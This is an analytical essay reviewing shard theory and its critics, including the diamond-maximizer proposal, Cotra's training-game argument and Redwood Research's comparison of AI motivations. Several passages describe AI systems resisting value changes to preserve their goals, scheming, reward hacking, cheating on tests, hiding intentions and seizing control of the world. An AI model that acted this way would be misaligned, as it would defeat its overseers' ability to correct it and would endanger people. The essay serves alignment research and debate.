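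*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) offers a more concrete picture, in which shards are stored behaviours. The network learns to produce a response that worked before, instead of searching for the best response each time. In Lang's description of this picture, every active shard scores the possible actions, and the network adds up the scores:

P(a) ∝ exp(s₁(a) + s₂(a) + …)

Here P(a) is the probability of action *a*, and s₁(a) is the first shard's score for it. Even with this formula, nobody could count the shards from the agent's behaviour. If an action's scores add up to 3, there might be one shard that gives it 3, or two that give it 2 and 1, or 5 and −2.

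Adding the scores is also only one way to combine them. Chan noted that the theory doesn't specify how much weight each shard has or how their bids combine. In his toy example, the agent follows one shard at a time. The table uses invented scores to compare the two rules for a baby with a juice shard and an equally strong shard for being near adults.

| Action | Juice shard's score | Adult shard's score | Probability if the scores add | Probability if one shard decides |
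|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the juice | 2 | 0 | 21% | 50% |
| Go to the adult | 0 | 2 | 21% | 50% |
| Ask the adult for juice | 1.5 | 1.5 | 58% | 0% |

The baby compromises more often than not under one rule and never under the other. Shard theory allows either rule, so researchers who watched the baby couldn't confirm or refute the theory until someone chose one.

Work on lampreys, a parasitic fish, suggests what a more specific version of shard theory would look like. Separate regions of a lamprey's brain handle behaviours such as tracking prey and fleeing, and each sends a bid to a structure called the striatum, which lets the strongest one through. This account identifies the bidders and states the rule for choosing between them, which shard theory does not do, although one reader cited the lamprey work as support for it.

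The measure of influence in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* helps make shard theory specific enough to test, because researchers could use it to determine how much a given set of computations matters. They would still have to decide where one shard ends and the next begins.

### Which training produces which values?

Charlie Steiner's *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* discusses a plan to use shard theory to build safe AI by choosing an AI's tasks and rewards so that it develops good values. Steiner objects that the plan depends on several choices the theory doesn't settle. He originally called these "magic", meaning steps that nobody knows how to do yet. Turner thought the word would mislead people and suggested "free parameters" for the title.

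One such choice is how difficult to make the tasks. If they are too simple, the AI can learn rules that have nothing to do with people. If they get hard too quickly, it may learn something that is better than nothing but isn't what the developers wanted. Steiner compares this to teaching someone chess by making them play Stockfish, a very strong program, and rewarding them for each piece they capture. They would learn to trade pieces rather than win. Developers would also have to decide whether to reward kindness towards individuals or groups, over what period, and what to do about ethical dilemmas.

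The AI may start to understand its own training and protect its current values. Steiner worries that if this happens too early, the AI will lock in crude goals, and if it happens too late, the AI will already be exploiting mistakes in the reward.

Turner answered that he had raised most of these points himself. He had proposed studying how different sequences of tasks affect what agents learn in video games and simulated robotics. He had also listed several of the open questions as "real research problems" in an essay about training an AI to value diamonds. He thought it quite plausible that values form so easily that most reasonable choices would work. Steiner asked how anyone would learn that. Turner said it could be true without anyone knowing it, and agreed that people would need more information to be confident.

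It is fair to reply that the theory's author had already listed this as an open question, but it is still open. The CoinRun experiments also suggest that small choices can matter a lot, at least in simple agents. The researchers had to find out by trial how often to move the coin, and they could not have worked out the figure from shard theory.

Chan had a related doubt about the thesis that developers can reliably shape an AI's final values. He looked at small networks that had learned clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round after reaching a maximum. The networks solve these sums by combining waves of a few frequencies. Chan trained four copies with the same settings, showing each one the same full set of data at every step. The copies differed only in their random starting values, but they settled on different frequencies. Three used four main frequencies and the fourth used three.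 The network's design also made a difference, as a simpler type with about as many connections used up to 50 frequencies.

If a network's solution to an addition problem depends on its random starting point, its values might too. But the comparison is limited, because networks that use different frequencies can still give the same answers. Shard theorists could accept a lot of variety in networks' internal mechanisms if the resulting behaviour were predictable. Chan himself thought that experiments should settle the question.

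### How would shards become an agent?

Alignment researcher Richard Ngo was blunter, writing that shard theory is neither a theory nor a hypothesis. He thought that, taken literally, it mostly restates what many machine learning researchers already assume, that a neural network is a set of heuristics.

Ngo's main regret was that shard theory's supporters had neglected the most interesting question, which is how a rational agent emerges from a collection of shards. Pope and Turner stressed that most shards are about as goal-directed as a thermostat, but Ngo was more interested in how such simple heuristics combine into an agent that plans. For example, he wanted an account of how an ordinary person's habit of caring about others can develop into something like a utilitarian's deliberate attempt to maximise everyone's welfare. Another commenter thought shard theory improved on earlier models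 but saw the same gap. The theory starts with rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate with each other, without explaining what happens in between.

Turner disagreed that this was just the usual assumption about heuristics. He took that assumption to mean a collection of shallow statistical rules, whereas shard theory is about how heuristics link together and gradually build up intelligence. The difference is real, but it makes Ngo's question more pressing, because the essays only sketch how this buildup happens.

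Turner accepted that the gap was substantial. He had described one possible path in the diamond essay, and he was trying to sketch, as a rough computer program, how an agent made of shards might plan while reflecting on itself. But he had burned out before getting past what he called "the 101-level content". People kept telling him that everyone already knew these things, and he felt that he wasn't getting his intuitions across. More theory also seemed less important while some of his basic suspicions hadn't been confirmed by experiment, including that real systems develop several shards for different situations. He decided to get experimental results instead, and the maze study later gave him some evidence for the suspicion about several shards.

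Turner expected a wide range of shard-based minds to settle eventually into something close to pursuing a single consistent set of preferences. The theory therefore fits both an agent with many separate goals, as an early stage, and an agent with one goal, as a late stage. Without an estimate of when the change happens, neither observation counts against the theory.

### Does the theory rule anything out?

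Pope and Turner anticipated the objection that shard theory could explain any behaviour, and they responded by trying to use it to explain a false claim, such as that sunflowers make people timid. A shard has to form from past rewards, and people's experiences with sunflowers include no rewards that would teach timidity. Shard theory therefore correctly implies that people have no such shard.

One reader wasn't convinced, because sunflowers resemble other things that people have found rewarding, such as quiet countryside, or anywhere that isn't school or work. When asked how those experiences would make anyone timid, the reader suggested that someone could be timid about nature in general, with sunflowers as a strong symbol of it. The reader thought shard theory explains too much if it can account for the sunflowers, and leaves too little room for thinking if it can't. For example, someone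 who sees a vandal destroying a friend's paintings will probably be upset just because they understand what is happening, whatever rewards they have had in the past.

The sunflower defence works only if nobody can choose the history of rewards after seeing the behaviour. This is easy to do with people, because nobody has a record of everything that rewarded a particular child, and scientists don't have a complete list of the circuits that give out the rewards. The rats that ran to the salt sprayer were close to a real version of the sunflower case, and Pope explained their behaviour by a special inborn mechanism. He may well be right, but a theory that lets people add such mechanisms when they need them rules out less than the sunflower example suggests.

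Another reader asked for predictions that could turn out false. A shard theorist replied that people's values depend so heavily on their past rewards, and on what they believed at the time, that many different sets of values are possible. The theorist thought it would be better to test the theory's assumptions. Shard theory would be seriously undermined if the brain didn't learn from rewards, or if evolution had built most values as separate modules. Those tests could refute the theory, but passing them wouldn't favour it over similar theories. Steven Byrnes, for example, has a different account of the brain, in which a large learning system develops under the guidance of a smaller inborn one. When Chan tried to distinguish the two accounts by saying that in shard theory only rewards, learning rules and a few reactions can be inborn, Byrnes replied that he more or less agreed with that too.

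The case that shard theory can be tested is much stronger for AI, because developers can record every task a model attempts and every reward it gets. Researchers could use these records to write down which shards they expect, and in which contexts, before testing the model. A strong goal that no past reward could have taught the model would be evidence against the theory. With a language model, however, a shard theorist could attribute that goal to the pretraining text. To rule that out, researchers would have to check for the goal before the rewards begin, or use a network that learns only from rewards.

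### Is the rival claim any easier to test?

Chan also doubted that reward is a poor description of what an agent ends up pursuing. Like Cotra, he expected training on many kinds of tasks to select for agents that aim at reward itself. He borrowed Rohin Shah's comparison between treating reward as the agent's goal and using Newtonian mechanics, which fails in important cases but works well as a first approximation.

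Turner replied with a story about a gunsmith who understands natural selection but not biology. The gunsmith reasons that sniper rifles would give wolves an enormous advantage, and concludes that wolves will evolve them. The advantage would be real, but no series of mutations leads to a rifle. To know this in advance, the gunsmith would need to know which mutations are possible. Turner thought people often used selection arguments to avoid working out such details, and so drew large conclusions without asking how strong the selection was or what variation it could act on.

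This is a good objection to careless selection arguments, but it is less damaging to Cotra's, because a model that can already reason about its raters is much closer to playing the training game than a wolf is to owning a rifle. The objection also applies to shard theory, because predicting which shards a model will develop requires the same details about what the network can already represent and what it tries during training.

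Cotra's claim is also compatible with many different psychologies, since it doesn't depend on what Alex ultimately wants. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, she also expects ordinary safety training to make Alex honest and obedient in everyday situations, as far as its developers can tell. So good behaviour in those situations isn't evidence against her claim, just as failing to find a shard isn't evidence against Pope and Turner's if the test may have used the wrong context.

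Cotra acknowledged in the *Appendices* that she couldn't easily describe a simple, realistic experiment in the near future that would change her beliefs much. She would change her mind mainly if someone showed her a flaw in the argument. The models of 2022 lacked enough creativity and situational awareness to play the training game. She compared the problem to that of aliens who learn that humans will land on their planet in ten years. They would learn little from experiments on mice about whether the humans meant to conquer them. Cotra called the analogy deliberately extreme and thought small models offered more hope than mice do, but said she took the analogy more seriously than most machine learning researchers seemed to.

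The evidence she did ask for was a run of correct predictions that training would fail to use an ability the model has. This puts most of the burden of proof on her opponents. She reasoned that anyone who expects a powerful model not to play the training game is claiming to know a particular way in which training falls short. That is reasonable if training reliably finds whatever earns the most reward, but much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether it does.

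Her reason for the lack of experiments no longer applies, because models now have a concept of graders. The researchers who changed o3's beliefs about its grader could have found that its behaviour stayed the same, which would have been strong evidence against her account. The later part of her argument, from playing the training game to seizing control, is still as hard to test as it was in 2022.

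### What has become testable?

After the maze study came out, a reader asked what it had to do with shard theory, apart from the people who did it. Turner answered with claims that are much more definite than those in the original essays. He said agents will have several goals that different contexts activate, that researchers can use the past rewards relevant to a situation to predict which goal it will activate, and that each goal consists of small circuits that they can manipulate separately. Researchers can check all three claims in a small network without first agreeing on how to count shards. Chan had suggested looking for shards in the agents that Langosco's team trained, and the maze network was one of them.

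In response to the results, a critic said they expected DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to improve its decisions, to produce an agent much closer to a pure reward maximiser on the same cheese task. The critic offered to bet on this, or to put up a small bounty for someone to run the experiment. In a discussion of *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities*, Turner said he wanted to read more about Dreamer and might take the bet. A mouse that always went to the cheese would count against the idea that agents generally develop several goals. It wouldn't show that the mouse wanted reward, because reaching the cheese and getting the reward would still be the same thing.

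In the discussion under Chan's critique, Turner also gave a probability of roughly 2 to 5 per cent that agents will end up basing their decisions mainly on something closely tied to reward, such as the stored number, and about 60 per cent that they will value reward for its own sake at least somewhat. The lower estimate is more useful as a test, because a single well-studied model could make it look badly wrong. The higher one is hard to test, since even a slight preference for reward would count. His two forecasts from December 2025 are stricter and have conditions that other people can check.

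Other parts of the theory have hardly developed. It still has no agreed rule for how bids combine, and no estimate of how quickly strategic shards should take over from simple ones or when an agent should start to protect its values. A supporter who commented on Steiner's essay was running experiments that might help explain this kind of reflection, and mentioned that Peli Grietzer was working on a theory of values that govern how people pursue a goal as well as which goal they pursue. Steiner replied that he would be surprised, and very interested, if the experiments could predict when an agent will begin acting to preserve its own goals.

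Researchers seem to have largely stopped pursuing shard theory as a single programme with its own vocabulary, and instead work on separate questions. Turner has continued to test parts of his 2022 account, for instance in the experiment where a model trained on honest solutions learned to cheat. Much of the other relevant work comes from people who don't call themselves shard theorists. Højmark and colleagues assume nothing about shards in their tests, and Mallen and Shlegeris incorporated one of Turner's examples into their own model.

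## Does shard theory rule out dangerous goals?

Shard theory's supporters don't claim that it rules out dangerous goals. Pope told Filan in 2023 that the theory can't rule out evil, because some people are evil and it has to account for them too. But if learning from prediction and reward gave most people some concern for others, similar training might do the same for an AI. Turner tried to describe in detail how developers could give an AI a value they chose.

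### Training an AI to want diamonds

Turner, writing as TurnTrout, set out the proposal in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). Its aim is to train an AI that makes lots of diamonds. He chose diamonds because they are far simpler than human values but still test whether developers can give an AI a goal they have chosen. The proposal counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone, as long as it then makes plenty of diamonds. Turner invented many of the details, and he thought language models were a more likely route to very capable AI than the robot he describes.

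The AI starts with pretraining on data that includes more about diamonds than usual, so it acquires the concept of a diamond. It then learns to move around by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them.

Next, developers reward the AI for approaching a diamond. It might instead learn to approach all gems, or anything shiny, so they also penalise it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. "Diamond" should then be one of the few concepts in the network that separate the rewarded cases from the penalised ones, and rewards should strengthen a rule that uses it. Turner wants this to happen before the AI knows it is in training, because an AI that knew might approach the right objects only to stop training from changing its values.

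The tasks then get harder, progressing from walking to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and then solving increasingly difficult mazes, but each one ends with a diamond. Rewards strengthen maze-solving only in mazes, but they strengthen the diamond shard in every task. In the worked example with eleven tasks, the feature common to all the tasks grew fastest, and Turner makes diamonds that common feature.

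Reward is common to all the tasks too. Turner expected the AI to form only a weak shard for reward, because it would want diamonds before it understood its training. In 2025, he withdrew this argument about timing for pretrained models. The diamond AI is also pretrained, so his concession weakens the proposal.

Developers also offer the AI gambles. They penalize it for taking two diamonds for certain and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five. The gamble is worth 2.5 diamonds on average, so this teaches the AI to care about the expected number of diamonds and not just the nearest one.

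Eventually the AI understands its own training. It predicts that changing its values would lead to fewer diamonds, so it avoids such changes. It waits until it can take over the world, kills everyone, and then works on improving itself without losing its values.

Finally, its shards bargain with each other. Suppose one shard makes the AI stop to look at a nearby diamond, and it misses a chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. If it had collected the 100 first, it could have looked at the nearby one afterwards, so that order is better for both shards. Turner thinks bargains like this would merge the shards into one stable set of preferences, in which diamonds would count most but power, reward, games and human approval would also count.

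### Why imperfect values might be enough

In a footnote, Turner describes the equivalent for people as an AI that "really helps people, among other goals". He doesn't think developers have to define the goal exactly. The diamond AI seeks typical diamonds, just as people come to love their friends without a precise definition of friendship. He also expects a few mistaken rewards to weaken a value gradually, not ruin it. If the AI has a strong shard for caring about people, that shard can influence the final bargain and secure them a share of the future.

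Having some shard that concerns people isn't enough to protect them, though. The diamond AI has a weak shard for human approval but still kills everyone. That shard is active mainly near people, in settings like those of early training, and it favours their approval rather than their welfare. To protect people, a shard would have to be strong and stay active while the AI was planning something far away from them. Human altruism often doesn't work this way, as people's indifference to distant children shows. Turner agrees that replacing diamonds with human values makes the problem harder, but he doesn't think it changes the problem fundamentally.

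### Pope's reasons for optimism

Pope would rather give an AI human values by imitating the process that produced them, because people can't list everything that matters in their own values. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more accurately than a painter can, but loses the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. A painted copy keeps something of these even if nobody thought to ask for them. Pope told Filan that current training already closely resembles the process that produced human values.

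Pope also thinks the most important value, wanting to go on being good, is simple, and that an AI with this value doesn't need anyone's exact values. Neural networks tend to learn rules whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly. Pope thinks "always be honest" is such a rule, unlike "be honest unless this person won't notice", because tiny details can determine whether the person will notice.

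Filan replied that "always do what people rate highly" looks just as simple. An honest AI would have to work out where the ratings were wrong and depart from them. Pope agreed that training pushes models towards whatever people rate highly, but he expected them to repeat the kinds of thinking that had earned good ratings, not to seize the rating system. This part of his optimism therefore depends on the disputed claim about reward.

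Pope had also been asking OpenAI's models philosophical questions. In one, an AI considering experimental brain surgery on someone simulates the result. The simulated patient is delighted, but says he would never have agreed beforehand. Early models recommended going ahead, whereas GPT-4 treated the change in his preferences as a warning. Pope doubted that OpenAI had trained its models on such questions. He also pointed out that everybody knows a molecular factory shouldn't take people apart, even though nobody knows which proteins would build one.

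These examples show that a model can understand what people want, which is different from caring about it. Mythos 5 could say that an attack would harm real people and still carry it out. When Filan asked Pope what shard theory itself contributed to his optimism, Pope said it was mainly the assurance that this kind of training can produce real values at all. The rest of his optimism came from what he knew about neural networks and from how reliably people acquire their values.

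### Would the AI really want diamonds?

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied to Turner in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). He thought the training would produce "an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds". If developers added tasks that required real thought, he argued, they would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

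Turner answered that his plan already included hard tasks. He thought rewards could even take the AI beyond human ability by getting it to recombine skills it had learned from people. Similarly, simple formulas often beat experts by weighting the same factors better. Language models have since become highly capable through pretraining and rewards on many kinds of task, so a lack of intelligence no longer looks like the main problem. The extra goals are a more serious problem, and Turner agreed that they would form.

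Soares also expected the AI to pick up values that only resemble a love of diamonds, such as a liking for glittering things or for stones cut in a certain style. In training, acting on any of these values would lead to diamonds. A very powerful AI could satisfy them better with something else, and might fill the universe with that. Turner asked why the AI would have these values instead of a diamond shard rather than alongside one. A diamond shard would oppose any plan that produced no diamonds. Turner accepted that the shard might not form properly, and called this one of the main ways his story could go wrong.

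His reply works only if the shard uses the right concept, and training may not use that concept even if the model has it. Pope told Filan that pretrained language models often have a good internal concept of whether one sentence implies another, but that a model fine-tuned to make this judgement sometimes relies instead on how many words the sentences share. It then gets every training example right but fails on new ones.

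The same research also partly supports Turner, because the fine-tuning examples predict which concept the model will rely on. That is why he includes the sapphire and the chairs. Developers would still have to think of every misleading cue and supply a counterexample. They might manage this for diamonds, but it would be harder for kindness because far more things can be mistaken for it.

Two commenters on Soares's post argued over whether human evolution shows that such values stop leading to the outcome they were selected for. One asked whether people stop having children as they become more capable, given that evolution gave them separate desires for sex and for their children's safety instead of a single desire for descendants. The other replied that to some extent they do. People with more education and income tend to have fewer children, and contraception lets them have sex without having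 any. A birth rate below replacement leads towards no descendants over many generations. The first commenter objected that this is still a long way from an AI that cares nothing for people. Both have a point, since most people still want children, but technology has made it much easier to satisfy the related desires without having them.

### Where a plan could fail

*Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan* (2022) came out of an hour Thomas Kwa spent with Udell looking for weak points in a three-stage plan. First, researchers would measure how rewards shape behaviour in existing models. Second, they would use this knowledge to give a powerful model shards for corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct it. Third, they would make the model far more capable and let its shards settle into stable values.

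The measurements could be useless if the relationship between rewards and behaviour is too complicated to understand, or if it changes in stronger models. A model might also pretend to be corrigible. In the last stage, a few shards might eliminate the others. Corrigible shards could lose influence if they stayed simple while the others became more sophisticated, or if nothing in the model's new surroundings activated them.

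The plan could also produce a safe model that does nothing useful. Suppose some shards pursue an alien goal, and others vote against any plan that would harm people. As the first group gets better at planning, the second rejects a growing share of its plans, until hardly any are left.

Kwa doubted that bargaining between shards could fully explain human values. He traced his own concern for animals to its high status in his culture, an abstract comparison with human suffering, and a month of veganism that he hoped would clear his moral thinking. He didn't believe one shard had simply beaten another. If reflection in an AI is equally complicated, developers will struggle to predict where it leads.

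Turner replied briefly and left most of these points unanswered. He objected mainly to Kwa's suggestion that shard theory faces much the same problems as an older approach, in which developers specify the right goal and then get the model to adopt it. Turner thought the older approach worked against the way minds naturally learn. Kwa then softened his conclusion a little, saying it wasn't clear that the shard theory version was substantially easier.

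### How many values could become one

The worry that a few shards will eliminate the rest is close to a prediction of shard theory itself. Chan's fifth thesis is that shards that pursue a goal strategically in all contexts will take control. Hiding the Oreos to stay healthy, for example, prevents the shard for eating them from earning rewards, while the shard for staying healthy continues to earn rewards.

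Chan's toy model, in which the agent follows one shard at a time, shows how far this could go. With two shards, the agent follows the weaker one with probability

1/(1 + e^d)

where d is the gap between their scores. If the shards start out equal, each decides half the time. Once the strategic shard is ahead by 1, the other decides 27 per cent of the time. At a gap of 3 the figure is 5 per cent, and at 5 it is below 1 per cent. The weaker shard never disappears, but it hardly matters.

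Reflection could have a similar effect. A commenter on Soares's post expected it to favor the shards most closely tied to planning, such as one for doing science or seeking power. Other shards would be like an urge to eat ice cream, which people plan around without thinking eating ice cream is morally important. The commenter feared that an AI's safe habits would be like this too.

Ngo describes another route in *Value systematization* (2023). An agent may come to see its many values as special cases of one simpler, broader value. A person who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying when that is useful. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to want power over the world. The result can also be good. For example, an AI that values obedience and human morality might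 come to want to do what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

Ngo thinks this is the most plausible way for an AI to acquire a goal that makes a takeover attractive. It could also happen late, because an AI might simplify its values only when it faces a new situation, just as a politician may think seriously about how to use power only after winning an election. Tests before then would accurately show a mostly well-behaved model.

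A reader asked why an agent that valued several things would replace them with one simpler value, when it could use that value as a shortcut and keep checking the results against the originals. Ngo replied that the original values often give no clear answer, such as when they conflict or it is uncertain what counts as a lie. That explains why an agent might look for a broader principle, but it's less clear why the agent would accept one that overrode the values it was trying to clarify.

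Ngo also sees forces that work against simplification. Gradient descent changes a network's values slowly. Artificial networks also have less need than brains to save space, so an AI may simplify its values less than people do. Training can also narrow a value. For example, an AI that wants resources in general might come to want only money if money is the only resource in its later training.

Bargaining could also preserve several values. Turner told Soares that shards which merely compete for resources can trade, perhaps by using one kind of comet to make diamonds and another to make staples. He expected a shard to be in more danger if it directly opposed powerful shards. Soares gave the example of someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment feels much stronger than the unease, but it may not survive reflection. Turner admitted this remained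 a legitimate worry.

A bargain protects only the values that have some influence when the AI makes it. One commenter proposed treating reflection as a context like any other, so that developers could reward the AI for reaching the right conclusions while it reflects. This might help if developers could tell a sincere conclusion from one the AI expected them to like.

Pope doubted that shards could ever bargain completely, which is a reason to expect some mixture of values to last. But he also saw a danger in human reflection, because a person can adopt an entirely new moral philosophy without any outward sign. He told Filan it was good that GPT-4 changed its connections only when developers trained it on text they could see. An AI with a lasting memory has less of this protection, because it can carry a new conclusion from one task to the next without further training.

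### Power without a drive for reward

In Turner's story, the diamond AI has little interest in reward, yet it hides its intentions and takes over the world. Power would help it make diamonds, as it would help with almost any large goal. The AI also has a shard that seeks power for its own sake, because gaining power was useful in many training tasks. Training did not have to reward the AI for seizing server farms, because once the diamond shard can use the AI's general ability to plan, it can favour plans unlike anything in training. Pope's remark that an AI might want control of the reward button to protect its values describes the same motive on a smaller scale.

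Pope was more doubtful about schemers, which would seek high reward in training to keep their real goals safe. He asked Filan to imagine someone who wants there to be as many geese as possible. If this person pursued the most rewarding experiences available to protect that value, they might take a lot of cocaine, which would do little to increase the number of geese.

The comparison with cocaine is weaker than it looks, because cocaine rewards people whatever they are thinking about. A scheming model is rewarded for doing a task well, and it may do so by thinking about how to protect its goal. The reward could then strengthen that thinking, according to shard theory's own account of learning.

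### Which kind of model is most dangerous?

Scheming is the most dangerous of the three kinds of motivation that could earn the highest score in training. A schemer's copies all share a goal that requires control of the world, and they can wait for a good opportunity. Redwood Research considers reward-seekers safer, partly because developers can easily give them a high reward. Each copy of a reward-seeker also seeks only the reward for its own task, so it would readily report another copy's misbehaviour. And since it can't wait years for its reward, developers will probably notice some of its cheating early.

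A reward-seeker could still contribute to a catastrophe by doing work that only looks good. It tries to do well only where someone might check, and AI safety research is harder to check than research on making AI more capable. So developers could enter a period of rapid progress with false confidence in their safety plans.

A reward-seeking model's goal may also be unstable. When there is no reward to pursue, the model may have to reconsider its goal. A single copy might pick up an ambitious long-term goal this way, or while working on a very ambitious task, and pass it on to other copies through shared memory or messages. Redwood Research cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which kept calling itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X, as an example of a strange trait spreading.

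Because a reward-seeker is easy to satisfy, another AI or a person trying to take power could easily bribe it by promising a reward for its help. A capable enough reward-seeker might also take control just to secure its reward, since people could change their minds about giving it.

Redwood Research thinks much of this also applies to models that are neither schemers nor fitness-seekers. A model with a mixture of narrow values is probably neither, but how dangerous it is depends on which values it has. A model that wants tests to pass will produce the same superficially good work as one that wants reward. If it also cares a lot about its users, it might refuse a bribe that a pure reward-seeker would take. The table extends the comparison to a model with mixed values, using the arguments about shards and reflection.

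| | Reward-seeker | Schemer | Mixture of narrow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do its copies work towards one goal? | Usually not: each wants reward for its own task | Yes | Only where the same values are active |
| What would satisfy it? | A high reward, which is cheap | Control of the world's resources | It varies: passing tests is cheap, but a desire for power isn't |
| Would developers notice early? | Probably | Probably not | Only in the contexts they examine |
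| How might it lead to a takeover? | It secures its reward by force, or helps someone who promises one | It waits until it can win | A shard for power gains control, or reflection produces one broad goal |

### What is left of Cotra's argument?

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* starts from the premises that a model understands how people score it and that raters' mistakes sometimes reward deceit. Shard theory leaves both premises in place but disputes the next step, in which training teaches the model the general strategy of playing the training game. Training can still strengthen deceit in situations where it has been rewarded, but according to shard theory, this doesn't have to become a general pursuit of the highest score.

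The original argument for the last step, from that strategy to seizing power, fails because a model that isn't trying to maximise its score has no reason to seize the computer that records it. But Cotra also argued that a model with other motives could usually satisfy them more easily without human control. The diamond AI, invented by a leading shard theorist, is one such model.

In Cotra's story, the strategy that makes Alex score well in training also leads to a takeover once one is possible. More has to go wrong before a model made up of shards takes over. Gaining power would have to serve the goals of some of its shards, and those shards would have to outweigh any that steered it away from a takeover. Training could easily meet the first condition, because seeking resources is useful in so many tasks. The second depends on how shards combine when a model reflects on them, and shard theory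 still has no agreed rule for that.
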